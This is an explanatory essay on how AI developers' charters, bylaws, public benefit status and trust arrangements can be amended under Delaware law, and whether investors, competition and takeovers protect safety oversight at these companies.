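# Charter and governance changes at AI developers, and whether markets and investors protect safety oversight

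## How AI companies are legally built and how their governing documents are amended

An AI developer is usually a corporation, a legal person created when its founders file a certificate of incorporation with an American state. The certificate gives the company's name, purpose and classes of stock. Stockholders elect a board of directors, which hires the chief executive and oversees the managers. The certificate ranks above the company's other documents, which range from bylaws to policies on its website. OpenAI, Anthropic and several competitors have written safety commitments into one or more of these documents, and nearly all of the documents have some procedure for changing them.

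Most of the relevant law is Delaware's. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is incorporated there, according to its announcement of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body with power over board seats). OpenAI's nonprofit is also a Delaware corporation, while Elon Musk's xAI started under Nevada law. Delaware's statute is designed to let founders put almost any lawful arrangement into a certificate of incorporation and to let their successors remove almost any of it. It is therefore usually more useful to ask who must agree to remove a safety commitment than whether the commitment is valid.

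### What counts as safety oversight

Safety oversight means four powers held by people other than management: to obtain information about a model's safety, to delay or stop the model, to replace directors, and to hold directors to a duty to weigh safety. A company can employ hundreds of safety researchers and still have no such oversight if they all answer to the chief executive. By this definition, a change to the wording of a mission statement matters only to the extent that it takes one of these powers away from someone or makes it harder to use.

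In an ordinary corporation, stockholders hold most of the power. Anthropic explains that only they can elect directors, remove them and sue them. Directors also often receive part of their pay in stock, which gives them a further incentive to pursue financial returns. Anthropic argues for a different structure because the general public cannot bargain with an AI developer. Customers, workers and suppliers deal with the company directly and can negotiate terms that reflect how the deal affects them, but the public has no contract with the company and no way to charge it for a risk. Every special structure in the industry is an attempt to give some of that power to a person or body that cares about that risk.

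### The certificate of incorporation

The certificate is the hardest document to change. Under section 242 of Delaware's corporation law (Delaware Code, *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*), the board must pass a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable. The holders of a majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote must then approve it. Because the majority is counted from all outstanding stock entitled to vote, not voting has the same effect as voting no. Almost any provision can be amended, and section 242 expressly lists the company's "powers and purposes", which is where a mission would be.

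H2O's *DGCL Sec. 242*, a chapter in an open law casebook, explains that stockholders cannot start an amendment and that nobody can amend the certificate against the board's will. The board can even drop an amendment after stockholders have approved it, if the resolution proposing the amendment allows this. Changing a safety clause in the certificate therefore requires both the board and the stockholders to agree, but section 242 contains no test of whether the change harms people outside the company.

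The protection that double consent gives depends on who holds the votes. Under section 212 in the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, each share carries one vote unless the certificate provides otherwise. Where some shares carry more, every "majority of the stock" in the statute means a majority of the votes. This is the legal basis of supervoting stock. If a founder holds 10 of a company's 100 shares, and those 10 carry ten votes each while the rest carry one, the founder casts 100 of 190 votes, or 52.6%, while owning a tenth of the company. If a founder's shares carry *k* votes each and all others carry one, the founder has a majority with more than 1/(*k* + 1) of the shares, or about 9.1% at ten votes a share. Such a founder can give the stockholders' consent alone and also elects the directors, who give the board's consent.

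A smaller class of stock can still have a veto. Under section 242, an amendment that would adversely alter the powers, preferences or special rights of a class needs the approval of a majority of that class, even if its shares carry no vote on anything else. Courts read this narrowly. Fox Corporation has one class of stock with votes and another with almost none, and in 2022 its board proposed to shield its officers from damages for careless decisions. Holders of the second class said this reduced their right to sue and so needed their consent. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed in 2024, holding that the ability to sue comes with stock in general and is not a special right of one class. If a certificate gives one class the power to elect three directors, that class can therefore veto the removal of that power, but a majority of all the votes can repeal a general duty on the board to weigh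 safety, because that duty belongs to no class.

Founders who want more protection can add a supermajority clause to the company's certificate, an optional step that is the strongest protection against amendment the statute offers. Section 102(b)(4), in the Delaware Code's *Formation*, lets a certificate require a larger vote of stockholders or directors than the statute does, for any corporate action. Section 242(b)(4) prevents a bare majority from repealing such a clause by requiring the same larger vote to alter it. If a certificate required 80% of the votes to amend its safety provisions, it would take 80% to change either those provisions or the voting requirement itself.

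Under section 228, unless the certificate rules it out, stockholders with enough votes to pass a measure can act by signing a written consent, without a meeting, a vote or prior notice to the others. The company must give the other stockholders "prompt notice" afterwards, but the amendment probably stands even if it doesn't. *Chancery Court Finds Notice to Non-Consenting Stockholders Not a Precondition*, by Reder and Haskins, describes a 2018 decision, *Brown v. Kellar*, in which Delaware's Court of Chancery held that the notice is a later obligation and, barring "unique circumstances", not a condition of validity. The founder with 52.6% and a friendly board could therefore rewrite an unprotected certificate in a day, and the other investors would learn of it only afterwards.

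The public can learn of a charter amendment by checking the company's state filings. In Delaware, an amendment takes effect only when the company files it with the Secretary of State, and a certified copy serves as evidence in court. The filing contains the new text and a statement that the company followed the required procedure, but the company need not give its reasons. Anyone checking has to read later filings as well as the original document, because under Delaware law the "certificate of incorporation" includes every later filing that amends it, such as merger papers.

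Listed companies face a lighter rule when they amend their certificate to raise the number of shares they may issue. They generally need only more votes for than against, not counting abstentions, unless the certificate expressly requires more. Text in force since August 2026 narrows what counts as such a requirement. The rule doesn't mention safety, but issuing new shares can dilute existing shareholders' votes on the matters described above.

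### Bylaws, agreements, mandates and policies

Bylaws are the internal rules on meetings, directors and committees, and they may not contradict the certificate. Section 109 gives stockholders the power to change them. The certificate can give directors the same power, and commonly does, but it cannot take the power away from stockholders. Either group can then change the bylaws without the other, whereas amending the certificate requires both. This means either group could abolish a safety committee that exists only in the bylaws. Unless the company has set its own figures, a majority of shares must be represented at a stockholder meeting and a majority of those must vote in favor, so just over a quarter of all shares can be enough to change the bylaws. With a quorum of one third, the lowest the statute allows, just over a sixth can be enough. Companies do not file their bylaws with the state.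 A listed company must report amendments to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, but a private company can keep them confidential.

Stockholder agreements are contracts, so the parties propose and approve changes on whatever terms the contract sets. Outsiders have no vote and often can't get a copy. In a voting trust, for instance, stockholders transfer their shares to a trustee who votes them all together, and section 218 requires the company to keep a copy of the agreement open to its stockholders and the trust's beneficiaries, but not to anyone else. Agreements are useful for safety oversight mainly because they can create information rights, obliging a company to answer questions that no statute obliges it to answer.

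A board committee usually gets its powers from a board resolution, in a document that companies call its mandate or, confusingly, its charter. The board adopts the mandate and can rewrite it at the next meeting without a stockholder vote or a state filing. The directors can therefore take away a committee's power to stop a model's release, unless the certificate, a bylaw or an agreement with an outside party protects that power.

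The lowest-ranking documents are published policies, including the safety frameworks in which developers set out which model capabilities require which safeguards. Managers draft them, the board may or may not approve them, and stockholders do not vote on them. Because they are written for publication, they are the most visible of all the documents when they first appear, but company law does not require a company to give notice when it changes one.

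This is the default order, and it can differ at actual companies. An agreement that can't be amended without an independent trustee's signature may be harder to change than the certificate of incorporation of a company whose founder holds a majority of the votes.

### Ways around the certificate

A merger can change a company's certificate without going through section 242. Two companies merge when both boards approve an agreement and holders of a majority of each company's outstanding voting stock adopt it. Under section 251, in the Delaware Code's *Merger, Consolidation or Conversion*, that agreement may restate the surviving company's certificate "in its entirety", even if the other company is a newly formed shell. The certificate changes automatically when the merger takes effect.

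Changing a charter through a merger takes the same simple majority as amending it directly, but can avoid a class veto. Section 242 gives a class its own vote on amendments that adversely affect it, while section 251, which governs mergers, has no matching provision. Careful drafters therefore protect important class rights with a clause in the certificate that covers changes "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Supermajority clauses need similar wording, because one that mentions only amendments leaves room for dispute about whether a merger triggers it, which is best resolved before anyone attempts one.

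Every stockholder, with or without voting rights, must receive at least 20 days' notice of a merger meeting, along with the merger agreement or a summary of it. The public gets less information, because the company may file a short certificate of merger instead of the agreement. That certificate must still state any changes to the certificate of incorporation, so those changes become public even if the merger agreement does not.

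Some mergers need no stockholder vote. The surviving company can skip the vote if its certificate does not change and it issues new shares equal to no more than 20% of those already outstanding. A company can also place itself under a new holding company without a vote, but the holding company's certificate must match the old one except for a few formalities such as the name. Neither exception is much use to someone who wants to delete a safety clause, but the one for tender offers is more useful. A buyer who makes a public offer for all the voting stock of a listed company, and ends up with enough shares to approve the merger, can complete it without a vote.

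A company can also leave its certificate unchanged and move the business to another company. Under section 271, in the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*, a board and a majority of the voting stock can approve the sale of substantially all of a company's assets. The models then belong to a buyer with its own certificate, and the promises in the old certificate bind only the shell company that sold them.

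Amendments, mergers and asset sales all require board approval, so whoever elects a majority of the directors can block all three by electing people who will not propose them. Of the four oversight powers, the power to replace directors does the most to protect the others.

### Who can replace the board

Several devices slow the use of that power or give it to someone who would not normally hold it. A staggered board divides its directors into classes, normally three, and stockholders elect one class each year. Anyone who wins control of the votes needs two annual meetings to replace a majority, and in the meantime can usually remove the sitting directors only for cause. This delay can protect directors who take safety seriously from impatient investors, but it also protects directors who neglect safety from people who want to improve it.

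American stock exchanges define a "controlled company" as one in which a single person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for directors. Exchange rules normally require a majority of independent directors, along with independent committees for nominations and pay. A controlled company may opt out of these requirements, though it must still have an independent audit committee. Supervoting stock often gives a founder more than half of the votes, which allows the company to have fewer independent directors who might object to the founder's decisions.

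A purpose trust serves a goal instead of beneficiaries, so it has no beneficiaries who can sue a trustee for neglect. Delaware permits these trusts, and its statute lets the trust document name who can enforce them. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman describe the one they drafted as outside counsel, in which trustees hold a special class of stock that elects part of the company's board. The trust document allows enforcement by the company and by groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough. It does not name the general public, although the trust's purpose is the long-term benefit of humanity. A trust with its own class of stock also has the class veto in section 242, unless the company's documents provide another way to change the trust's powers, as Anthropic's do.

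### Four structures

AI developers have used four broad structures, and a company can have more than one at once. An ordinary for-profit corporation has the defaults described above. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance returns against other interests. In a nonprofit-controlled company, a charity chooses the board of the business. The fourth structure, the capped-profit company, was never a legal form of its own. OpenAI built its capped-profit company in 2019 as a partnership and later used a limited liability company. In both forms, the owners' agreement sets most of the rules. OpenAI's agreement limited what investors could earn and left the excess to the nonprofit.

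| Structure | Directors' duties | Who can sue over them | Who can end the special status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary for-profit | Loyalty and care, owed to the corporation and its stockholders | Stockholders, with no minimum holding | There is none to end |
| Capped-profit | Whatever the owners' agreement lays down | Parties to the agreement, on its terms | Parties to the agreement, including the nonprofit where it has control |
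| PBC | Balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit | Stockholders with 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less | The board and a majority of the outstanding votes, unless the certificate asks for more |
| Nonprofit-controlled | The nonprofit's directors serve its charitable purpose; the subsidiary's directors have the duties of its own legal form | For the charity, mainly the attorney general; for the subsidiary, its owners | The nonprofit's board, subject to the attorney general's objection |

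This table lists OpenAI's old structure in two rows, capped-profit and nonprofit-controlled, and its present structure in the last two. The PBC row needs the most explanation because both OpenAI and Anthropic now use that form.

### Public benefit corporations

Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a public benefit corporation (PBC) to name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate. The PBC must be managed to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by its conduct, and the named benefit. Anthropic names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Section 365 makes this balancing a duty of the directors. The statute assigns no weights to the three considerations and ranks neither safety nor money above the other.

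The duty is also very easy to satisfy. A director meets it by making any informed, disinterested decision, except one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning stock in the company does not by itself make a director interested. So a board that read the safety evaluations, discussed them, and released the model anyway for commercial reasons has very likely complied.

Section 102(b)(7) lets a certificate of incorporation free directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365(c), a director without a conflict of interest who fails to strike the required balance among interests has committed neither, unless the certificate says otherwise. A disinterested director of a PBC with the usual liability clause therefore owes no damages for getting the balance wrong. A plaintiff can still seek a court order to do or undo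 something, which could matter for a model the company has not yet released but matters much less for one that is already out.

Section 367 lets stockholders sue to enforce a PBC's balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. According to H2O, an ordinary corporation has no minimum holding for stockholders who sue on its behalf. In a private company worth $400 billion, a 2% stake is worth about $8 billion, so only large investors, founders and perhaps a few early employees could meet the threshold. Once a company lists its shares, holders of $2 million worth qualify. Listing therefore makes this one legal tool available to far more stockholders, even though many people expect it to weaken a company's mission.

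The people a PBC exists to benefit cannot sue. Section 365(b) provides that directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit or in the company's conduct. The practical reason is that an AI model might affect nearly everybody, and a director with an enforceable duty to each person could hardly decide anything without breaching one. But the duty to weigh the public's safety then depends on investors being willing to enforce it, perhaps at their own expense. Anthropic likewise says that its PBC status permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public.

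At least every two years, a public benefit corporation must send its stockholders a statement of its objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, factual information about that progress, and an assessment of whether it met the objectives. The certificate of incorporation or the bylaws may require the company to publish the statement or to have an outside body certify its performance. Without a publication requirement, the company need not share the statement with anyone but its stockholders.

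PBC status may matter more when a company is sold. Twitter is the usual example. In a 2026 Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis says Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. A PBC's board could have weighed factors other than price. The law firm WSGR was more guarded in a July 2020 client alert, writing that the form "may" relieve the pressure on a board to consider only short-term value in a sale. Few companies have tested this at scale, since the listed PBCs (Warby Parker, Lemonade, Veeva) are all much smaller than the big AI developers.

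It used to be hard for a Delaware company to stop being a PBC. The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) shows the old section 363, under which a PBC needed the approval of two thirds of its outstanding voting stock to delete or amend its public benefit. A merger that would turn its shares into shares of a company without that benefit needed the same vote, so a PBC could not avoid the requirement by merging under section 251. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020) describes two-thirds votes as the rule in almost all states with benefit-corporation laws.

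Delaware later removed its supermajority vote requirement to make it easier for corporations to become public benefit corporations (PBCs). According to WSGR, a corporation converting in 2013 needed approval from 90% of every class of stock, which the legislature cut to two thirds in 2015 and to a simple majority in 2020. The legislature also abolished the right of dissenting stockholders to have a court value their shares and the company buy them out. *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (Potter Anderson, 2020) and Sullivan & Cromwell (2020) both report that a majority of the outstanding shares is now enough to become a PBC or to stop being one.

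Before July 2020, the founder with 52.6% of the votes needed allies with another 14% to drop PBC status, and any group with just over a third of the votes could block the change. Since then, the founder and the board have been able to do it by themselves. A company may restore the old threshold by writing a two-thirds clause into its certificate, and section 242(b)(4) then protects that clause. The PBC label alone therefore doesn't show how hard a Delaware company's status is to remove. That depends on what its founders and investors chose, which can be checked in the certificate on file. In this industry, xAI is the company that has actually dropped its benefit status, though it did so under Nevada law.

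### What an attorney general can do

A nonprofit has no stockholders to vote on changes to its certificate. Under Section 242(b)(3), a majority of its directors can adopt and file an amendment, unless the certificate also requires a vote of members. On paper, this makes a nonprofit's certificate the easiest in the industry to amend, since a business corporation needs the approval of its stockholders as well as its directors.

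A charity holds its assets for a public purpose, and the state attorney general acts for the public in making sure they continue to serve it. In California, for example, a "public benefit corporation" is a charity and is unrelated to a Delaware PBC. California *Corporations Code section 5913* requires such a charity to give the attorney general 20 days' written notice before it disposes of substantially all its assets outside the ordinary course of its activities. Guidance from the California Attorney General adds that the charity needs prior written consent to merge with anything other than another charity or a religious corporation. The attorney general's rules on dissolution require it to obtain a written waiver of objections to how it distributes its assets. In Delaware, the current section 363 bars a nonprofit from merging with a PBC.

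An attorney general who objects to a charity's transaction can sue the charity, which gives the office bargaining power before any lawsuit begins. OpenAI faced two such attorneys general because it was a Delaware nonprofit with its operations in California. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced a "Statement of No Objection" to the company's restructuring after a review of more than a year. California's attorney general also chose not to oppose it after winning concessions on charitable assets and safety, as MLex's *California AG won't oppose OpenAI's recapitalization* (2025) reported. The commitments listed in JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* include advance notice to Delaware's attorney general of any major governance change, which no provision of the corporation statute would have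 given her.

Members of the public can ask an attorney general to use these powers. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, and OpenAI replied formally in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). Petitioners cannot make an attorney general act, however, and attorneys general are politicians with many other responsibilities. Their authority also depends on a charity being involved, and it covers OpenAI because a nonprofit controls the company. Delaware's statute on PBCs gives the attorney general no role in enforcing the balancing duty, so at a PBC that no charity controls, such as Anthropic, enforcement is left to the stockholders.

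## What competition, investors and takeovers can do about an amendment

Stockholders can do more to a board than sue it. They can vote against its proposals, refuse to buy new shares, sell the ones they hold, or accept a bid from somebody who will replace the directors. Customers can switch to a competitor. Many economists and corporate lawyers think this pressure makes legal limits on governing documents largely unnecessary, because investors and customers will punish managers who adopt bad rules. That argument is weaker for safety oversight, because the pressure depends on what a change costs the company's owners, while much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on other people.

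### The case for leaving it to investors

Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means wrote in 1932 that large companies had so many small stockholders that none of them had much reason to watch the managers, who could therefore pursue their own goals at the expense of profit. Henry Manne, a law professor, replied in *Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control* (1965). In the summary by FEE, a free-market foundation, managers have limited freedom as long as there is an active market for control of companies. Reason's *In Defense of the Corporate Coup* explains the mechanism. Poor management lowers the share price. A rival group of managers sees that the company would be worth more in its hands, buys enough stock to take control, and profits if the improvement exceeds the premium it paid over the market price. To keep their jobs, managers have to run the company well enough to make such a purchase unattractive.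 The argument depends on a premise that Manne stated himself, that share prices closely follow the quality of management.

Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel extended the argument from managers to the rules managers work under, in articles from the 1980s and in *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991). Founders who sell shares to the public can put almost anything in the certificate of incorporation, but buyers will pay less for shares with bad terms. Fischel applied this to non-voting stock in a passage quoted in R Street Institute's *The Demonization of Dual Class Shares*. If buyers value votes, shares without them sell for less, so "the organizers of the firm may be worse off, but investors are not." Founders therefore have a reason to offer terms that investors will pay for.

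Investors have bought shares with weak votes in large amounts. According to *Pricing Corporate Governance* (2023), more than 750 companies raised over $260 billion in initial public offerings from 2018 through 2022, and $126 billion of it went to companies with two classes of stock. An updated version of *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (2019) puts such companies at over 40% of the offerings in 2025. The buyers may have got a fair discount, or thought the founder's control was good for the company. But Bebchuk (2003) also considered other explanations for the antitakeover terms in the certificates of newly listed companies, including that buyers pay limited attention to these terms and price them badly. If so, market discipline is weak even at the first sale of shares, where in theory it should be strongest.

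### Amendments made after investors have bought

Lawyers call a change made after investors have bought their shares a "midstream" amendment. Jeffrey Gordon, in *Ties That Bond* (1988), and Lucian Bebchuk, in *Limiting Contractual Freedom in Corporate Law* (1989), argued that the case for trusting the share price at the first sale does not apply to midstream amendments.

Suppose a new term would please a founder but lower the company's value by $10 billion. A founder who owns the whole company and writes the term into the certificate before selling 90% of the shares receives $9 billion less for them and loses $1 billion on the remaining 10%, so the founder bears the entire cost. If the founder sells first and amends afterwards, the buyers have already paid, and the founder bears only the $1 billion. Let *L* be the loss to the company, *B* the private benefit to the founder, and *a* the fraction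 of the shares that the founder still owns after the sale. The founder adopts the term before the sale only if *B* > *L*, but after the sale *B* > *aL* is enough.

Buyers can anticipate this and might pay less from the start for shares in a company whose certificate is easy to amend. The discount protects them financially on average, but it does little to stop the amendment, because a founder who has already accepted the lower price gains nothing further by holding back. Founders who want the higher price have to limit their own power to amend the certificate, for instance with a supermajority clause.

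Gordon and Bebchuk both doubted that the other protection, the stockholder vote, would work, because a small holder cannot affect the result and so has little reason to study the proposal. Gordon added that managers can attach a harmful change to something stockholders want, such as a special dividend, or signal that they will hold back good investments until the change is approved. Bebchuk concluded that the law should restrict some amendments even if it does not restrict the original certificate of incorporation.

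*Amending Corporate Charters and Bylaws* (2017) contrasts these amendments with changes to an ordinary contract. Someone who dislikes a proposed change to a contract can end the relationship, which deprives the other side of what it expected to gain. A stockholder who dislikes an amendment can only sell to another stockholder. The company keeps the money it raised years ago, and the sale does it no direct or immediate harm.

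Easterbrook and Fischel knew about the difference, and relied more on votes and takeovers to police "latecomer terms" that had not gone through the first pricing. Some evidence supports their view. In 2003, Bebchuk set out to explain why companies going public were putting more antitakeover provisions in their certificates while stockholders of existing companies were increasingly voting against the same provisions. Dispersed stockholders were apparently tougher on these provisions when voting on amendments than buyers were when companies went public, which is nearly the reverse of what the theory predicts.

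But this only helps if objecting stockholders have enough votes. Google's later creation of non-voting shares also needed a stockholder vote, and *Corporate Control, Dual Class, and the Limits of Judicial Review* describes the result as a transfer of control rights from public shareholders to the founders. Since only the board can propose an amendment, stockholders who regret the loss of a safety committee cannot restore it on their own. In *Shareholder Voice in Corporate Charter Amendments*, Min (2018) wants state and federal authorities to secure procedures that give both stockholders and managers a meaningful voice.

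Nearly all of this literature is about managers enriching or protecting themselves at investors' expense. The debate over supervoting stock is old, yet Shill (2023) presents *The Social Costs (and Benefits) of Dual-Class Stock* as the first article to identify its costs to society rather than to investors. An amendment that weakens safety oversight may benefit both managers and investors, and in that case neither Gordon's worry nor Easterbrook and Fischel's reassurance applies.

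### Three amendments at a company worth $1,000 billion

The figures in this example are invented. An AI developer worth $1,000 billion has a safety committee that can delay the release of a model, and the board proposes to abolish that power. Faster releases are worth $20 billion to stockholders, but they also add $50 billion of expected harm, for example through a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the world $5,000 billion. The company expects to bear $5 billion of that harm. Stockholders therefore gain $15 billion, which raises the share price by 1.5%. Everybody else loses $45 billion, so society as a whole is $30 billion worse off.

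Investors in this example would vote for the amendment even if they understood the risk perfectly, so better disclosure would not help. Perfect liability law would not help either, because the company cannot pay out more than it is worth. A 1% chance of losing everything costs its stockholders about $10 billion, which is less than the $20 billion they gain. Once a possible harm exceeds the company's value, stockholders have no added financial reason to prevent a larger one.

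Now suppose the board instead proposes to entrench itself, for example by staggering the directors' terms, and this lowers the company's value by 1%, to $990 billion. Investors lose $10 billion and would like somebody to undo the change. A bidder who has to pay a 30% premium would spend $1,287 billion for a company worth $1,000 billion once the change was reversed, and so would lose $287 billion. The board could make 26 such changes in a row, each costing 1% of the remaining value, before a bidder could profit by reversing them all.

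In the third case the board again proposes to abolish the committee's power to delay releases, but this time customers would leave. Hospitals, banks and government agencies have treated the committee as a reason to trust the company, and losing their business would cost stockholders $30 billion. Stockholders would also gain $20 billion from speed and lose $5 billion from the harm, which would leave them $15 billion poorer overall. The stock price would fall by 1.5%, so a board that watches the price will leave the committee alone. Investor discipline does protect safety oversight in this case. The harm to outsiders would still be $45 billion, but it doesn't affect the outcome in either case.

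### When customers and funders matter

Product competition protects oversight when customers can see a lapse and would suffer from it. A bank cares a great deal whether the model it uses leaks account data, but has less reason to care whether that model helps a stranger attack somebody else's computers. Customers also can't respond to a loss of oversight they don't know about, and a board can rewrite a committee's mandate without telling them.

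Competition can just as easily work against safety. In an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have become much more cautious about dangerous questions. She asks whether the companies will rethink some of those guardrails as they face more competition, including from open-source Chinese models that will probably answer anything. Stock markets add to the pressure on companies that fall behind. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, reports that Samsung lost more than $120 billion in value as investors worried that it was losing the AI race. To a company in a race, the power to delay releases looks like the most damaging kind of oversight.

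The cost of capital matters when a company has to sell new shares, and how much it matters depends on the company's size and how much cash it needs. If the company worth $1,000 billion raises $50 billion, the new investors get 4.76% of it. If a change first reduces its value by 1%, they get 4.81%. Hardly any founder would give up control to save that difference. But a new funder can demand almost any term from a young company that will run out of money in six months.

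Funders may demand less safety oversight. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that venture capitalists spread their money over many companies in the hope of one or two very large successes, which gives them a reason to encourage risky strategies. But unusual oversight has not kept investors away from Anthropic, which has raised billions of dollars with a trust that elects some of its directors. Investors may value the trust, or they may expect it to cost them little.

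### Votes

Shareholders can vote down an amendment when no founder or allied group holds a majority of the votes, but somebody has to organize the opposition. Suppose an amendment destroys 1% of the value of a $1 trillion company. A person with $10,000 of stock loses $100. A fund that owns 5% of the company loses $500 million, which justifies some effort, but if the fund runs the campaign, it pays the full cost and gets only a twentieth of the benefit.

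Large funds have a reason to care about harm to outsiders that founders lack, because they own shares in some of those outsiders. In the first of the three amendments, stockholders gain $15 billion and others lose $45 billion. If half of this loss, $22.5 billion, falls on other listed companies, a fund that owns 5% of every listed company gains $0.75 billion from the amendment but loses about $1.1 billion on the rest of its portfolio, so it should vote no. This is probably the best argument that investors pursuing only money could protect safety oversight. But it requires the fund's managers to judge the effect on their whole portfolio, when clients and rivals often judge them on much narrower comparisons. It also requires their votes to count, which they don't in a company whose founder has 52.6% of the votes.

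### Takeovers and the duty to accept a high bid

The threat of a takeover can deter a harmful amendment when control is for sale and the amendment lowers the company's value by more than the premium a buyer must pay. At many AI developers control is not for sale, because a founder, a nonprofit or a trust holds the decisive votes. OpenAI, for example, could reject the $97.4 billion that a group led by Elon Musk offered in February 2025. The largest developers may also be too expensive to take over, since few buyers can pay a premium on $1 trillion. The threat may be weak even at ordinary companies. *Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?*, a review of empirical research on mergers, concludes that the market for hostile takeovers, which corporate theory relies on to discipline poor managers, "produces no meaningful benefits at all."

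A bidder who would earn more without safety oversight can also use a takeover to remove it. The directors' duties determine how they may respond to such a bid. In April 2022, Musk offered $54.20 a share for Twitter, about $44 billion in all. The directors first adopted a poison pill, which threatens to dilute a bidder who buys more than a set stake without the board's approval, but they accepted the offer eleven days after he made it. When Musk tried to withdraw that summer, Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase, and he completed it in October at the original price.

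Gadinis's view is that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing such a high price. This goes somewhat further than Delaware's case law. In *Revlon* (1986), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors who have decided to sell control must seek the best price they can reasonably get. Directors who have not put the company up for sale have more freedom. In *Airgas* (2011), the Court of Chancery let a board keep its poison pill against an all-cash offer at a large premium because the directors believed in good faith and on reasonable grounds that the company was worth more.

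Twitter's directors could therefore have refused if they had believed in a plan worth more than $54.20 a share, but distrusting Musk with a public forum would not have justified turning down a price they considered excellent. Directors of an ordinary corporation are in the same position when a bidder offers a high price and plans to disband the company's safety committee. A PBC's directors could refuse in order to preserve the committee, but a bidder who wins enough votes can replace them.

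### What the governance indices found

Economists have tried to measure whether terms that protect managers lower a company's share price. *Corporate Governance and Equity Prices* (2003), by Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick, scored about 1,500 large American companies in the 1990s, giving each a point for every one of 24 provisions that weakened stockholders' rights. An investor who bought shares in the companies with the strongest stockholder rights and bet against those with the weakest would have earned 8.5% a year more than the risk of those investments explained. Companies with strong stockholder rights also had higher valuations and profits. The study left out companies with two classes of common stock, the structure that matters most at Google and Meta.

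Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Allen Ferrell asked which of the 24 provisions were responsible. In *What Matters in Corporate Governance?* (2009) they built an entrenchment index from six of them:

- staggered boards
- limits on stockholders' power to amend the bylaws
- supermajority requirements for mergers
- supermajority requirements for amending the certificate
- poison pills
- golden parachutes, which are large payments to executives who lose their jobs in a takeover

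Companies with more of the six had lower valuations and worse returns between 1990 and 2003. The other 18 provisions showed no such association.

Bebchuk, Cohen and Charles Wang, in *Learning and the Disappearing Association between Governance and Returns* (2013), found that the link with returns held from 1991 to 1999 but not from 2000 to 2008, while the link with lower valuations remained. They think investors in the 1990s had not yet understood that badly governed companies would do worse, and so were repeatedly surprised by those companies' earnings. Once investors understood, share prices already included the discount, and trading on governance no longer earned extra returns. Shane Johnson, Theodore Moorman and Sorin Sorescu (2009) offered a different explanation, that the original result came from the industries the two groups of companies belonged to.

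If investors did learn, that mildly supports the theory that markets price governance terms. But they seem to have needed about a decade to price provisions that anyone could look up in public filings, and a safety committee's private mandate is much harder to find. The provisions also may not be the cause of a company's low valuation, because struggling companies have more reason to protect themselves from a takeover.

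A more basic limitation for safety oversight is that the indices measure what a term does for stockholders. A supermajority clause would count against a company in the entrenchment index whether it protected a lazy chief executive or protected a safety committee from repeal.

### How investors treated three companies with social missions

Etsy, an online market for handmade goods, listed its shares in 2015 with a certification from B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses companies' social and environmental conduct. It lost money that year and the next. In 2017 a hedge fund with about 2% of the stock began publicly pressing Etsy to cut costs and consider a sale. The board replaced the chief executive in May, and within two months Etsy had cut more than a fifth of its workforce. To keep the certification, Etsy would have had to become a PBC, which then required two thirds of the outstanding votes.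 In November it announced it would let the certification lapse.

In June 2020, shareholders of the French food company Danone voted, with about 99% of votes cast in favor, to make it an *entreprise à mission*, a French status under which a company writes social and environmental aims into its articles and a separate committee monitors them. Its shares did worse than those of competitors such as Nestlé. Two investment firms, the larger of which held about 3%, called for new leadership. In March 2021 the board dismissed Emmanuel Faber, the chairman and chief executive who had championed the mission, but Danone kept the legal status.

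By contrast, stockholders of Veeva, an American software company, voted in January 2021 to turn it from an ordinary listed corporation into a public benefit corporation, six months after Delaware made such conversions easier. Veeva was growing and profitable, and insiders still held shares with ten votes each.

Investors seem to tolerate a mission when returns are good and attack the managers when returns are poor. But three companies are a small sample, and poor results would have put Faber and Etsy's chief executive at risk even without a mission. Danone's investors also did not need to amend the governing documents. They removed Faber, the person most likely to use the mission against them, and anyone checking only the documents would have found no change.

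### Amoral drift

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales give a general account of how missions erode. They assume that many stockholders care about harm to others, but only to the extent that they feel responsible for it. Suppose a bidder offers a good price for a company and plans to abolish its safety committee. A stockholder with a few hundred shares might gladly give up the profit if the decision were theirs alone. But refusing to sell would lose them the premium and almost certainly save nobody, so they sell, and so do the others. Directors who foresee this abolish the committee themselves to keep their jobs. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift", and they think it would happen even without bidders, because directors believe they have a duty to maximize stockholders' returns.

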